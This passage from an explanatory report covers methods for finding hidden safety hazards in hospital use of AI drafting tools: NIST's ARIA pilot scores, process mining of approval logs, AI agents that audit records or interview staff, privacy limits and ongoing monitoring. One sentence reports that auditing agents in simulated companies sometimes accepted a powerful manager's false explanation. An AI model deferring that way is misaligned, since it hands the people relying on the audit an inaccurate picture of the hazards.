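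NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with people who tried to make them fail ("red teaming"), and with people who used them normally. Annotators assessed 508 of the resulting conversations, and human testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) gives example scores for validity and reliability on a scale where 10 is the riskiest:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Normal use |
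|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

With fixed prompts, the television application looked safer than it did in normal use, and the meal planner looked much riskier. This could be partly because only the tests with people include the testers' own opinions. But the annotators' scores for normal use, 3.58 for television and 3.56 for meals, differ from the fixed-prompt scores in the same directions. A more serious concern is that NIST used only three fixed prompts about television and eight about meals, one of which asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", and different prompts might have produced different scores.

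In all three examples, the overall score is the highest of the three results. The meal planner therefore scores 6.30 overall, and a reader who saw only the summary would not know that people who used it normally had much less trouble.

The pilot's field testing also differed greatly from a workplace. NIST describes its setting as "pseudo-real world conditions", and people planning a holiday in a test have no rota, queue of patients or colleague who may have checked already. NIST appears to have published no further scores, but it has begun to help organizations design their own tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft from August, sets out a four-stage method for fitting assessments to an organization's own goals, and NIST lists a September planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling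 and Skeadas, likewise proposes activities for field testing and red teaming where an organization deploys a system. A hospital that followed such guidance on its own wards would learn much more about them than it could from ARIA's scores.

### Reading the traces of work

*Process mining* uses the time-stamped records that software keeps to reconstruct how people work. Each record needs a case, an activity and a time, such as "draft 112, approved, 15:02". The mining software groups the records by case, counts how many cases followed each path, and compares the paths with the official procedure. On the batch-signing ward, it might show that pharmacists approved 70% of the drafts without opening them, opened and approved 23% unchanged, and edited 7%. Once the hospital has set up the query, repeating it takes almost no effort, and it covers nights and weekends when no observer is there.

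Process mining shows *work-as-recorded*, which is not the same as work-as-done. The records can show that someone opened a draft, but not whether they read it. If a nurse enters all the morning's doses at noon, the records show only the time of entry. Process mining would reveal this batch signing but miss the bedside reading that makes up for it, because the reading leaves no record. It would also miss work that staff do outside the hospital's systems, such as drafting a summary in ChatGPT.

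An AI agent could add some of the reasons behind working practices to the analysis by reading maintenance tickets and staff messages. For example, a message might show why a pharmacist took on a third ward, which no approval log would. The best auditing agents in Ma and colleagues' simulated companies found every known failure, but real companies keep less complete records.

Agents could also interview staff. One agent could put the same questions to sixty nurses at whatever hour suited them, which no safety officer could do in three days. It could ask the pharmacist which staff catch the errors that slip through, ask the nurses what the pharmacist checks, and compare the answers. No published study seems to compare what such an agent learns with what an observer sees. However, agents in Ma and colleagues' simulations sometimes accepted a powerful manager's false explanation, and staff may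 be guarded with software if their managers can read the transcript.

People tend to change what a record shows when they know someone is watching it. Suppose the chief pharmacist announces that any draft open for less than a minute will count as unread. A pharmacist can open ten drafts at once, answer the telephone, and then approve them all. The figures improve while the catch rate stays at 30%, and the hospital has lost its best indicator. A test using planted errors is harder to pass without reading the drafts, although staff may warn each other about the errors.

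Privacy is another reason for restraint. An agent that reads messages to find hazards also collects news of illnesses, complaints about managers and talk of joining a union. Staff who object may move their conversations to private phones, where the agent can't find evidence of hazards. Hazard analysis rarely needs names, since the share of unopened drafts on each ward is enough to tell the two wards apart. The hospital could count by ward and delete the individual records. But if one pharmacist covers a ward every afternoon, the ward's figure identifies that person, whose only protection is a credible promise that the figure won't be used for discipline.

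On balance, approval logs are much easier to justify using than messages. The hospital already keeps the logs to document patients' care, and analysts can use them to answer the most urgent question about the two wards with far less intrusion.

### Checking again after people adapt

Even a perfect analysis done on the first day can't include habits that form in the sixth month, so the hospital can turn each important assumption into a check with a date and an owner. For "the pharmacist opens each draft", the check might be a monthly log query. For "the nurses compare the list with the tablets", somebody might ask the temporary staff whether they have heard of this step. An update, a new rota or a new group of patients should prompt a check at once, as PHASE's scenarios about changing systems also imply.

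How often to check depends on how fast harm accumulates. If a careful pharmacist starts signing lists in batches the day after an annual review, about 950 extra wrong lists could reach patients before the next review. With a monthly check, the number would be at most about 80.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Suppose the hospital plants 20 errors a month and investigates whenever the pharmacist misses three or more. If the catch rate has fallen from 95% to 85%, the hospital would investigate in about 60% of months. If the rate is still 95%, the hospital would investigate needlessly in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. Planting more errors would improve both figures, but it would also make more work for the pharmacist and whoever corrects the misses.

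Somebody also has to look at the monitoring results. Uber seldom watched the recordings it had of its operators. A hospital may likewise neglect its monthly query after a quiet year, or it may relax the limit after each harmless alarm, as NASA's engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings.

### Matching remedies to missing facts

The remedies differ most in how they cope with the various reasons for a missing fact:

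| Remedy | Nobody wrote it down | Someone wrote it down wrongly | Someone is withholding it | It does not exist yet | The analysis changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA of the whole organization | If someone mentions it | Rarely helps | Rarely helps | Can describe it as a scenario | Does not help |
| FRAM | Yes, from people who do the work | Sometimes | Sometimes | Can suggest likely combinations | Does not help |
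| Organizational indicators | Only after someone measures it | Can repeat the error | Rarely help | Do not help | Suffer once they become targets |
| Observation and interviews | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, given trust | Do not help | Less of a problem on long visits |
| Staff participation | Yes, except for forgotten routines | Often | Depends on who is in the room | Staff can predict some of it | Does not help |
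| Staged trial with planted errors | Shows how people use the system | Yes, for the catch rate | Partly | Shows early habits only | Partly, if staff do not know which drafts |
| Process mining | Only if it leaves a trace | Sometimes | Sometimes | Does not help | Suffers once staff know |
| Interviewing agents | Possibly | Possibly | Doubtful | Do not help | Unknown |
| Continued monitoring | Only what it measures | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, once it appears | Can show the change afterwards |

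A trust with less than three days for each deployment can't use all of these. It could spend half a day on the approval log, a busy afternoon on the ward that looks worst, and an hour with its pharmacists and nurses together. The remaining time could go to repeating the log query after updates. Nobody has tested this division of time, but its advantage is that the analyst can use each step to decide where to look next. The analyst can find out from the log which ward signs in batches, see why during the afternoon there, and learn from the nurses what has been keeping the patients safe.
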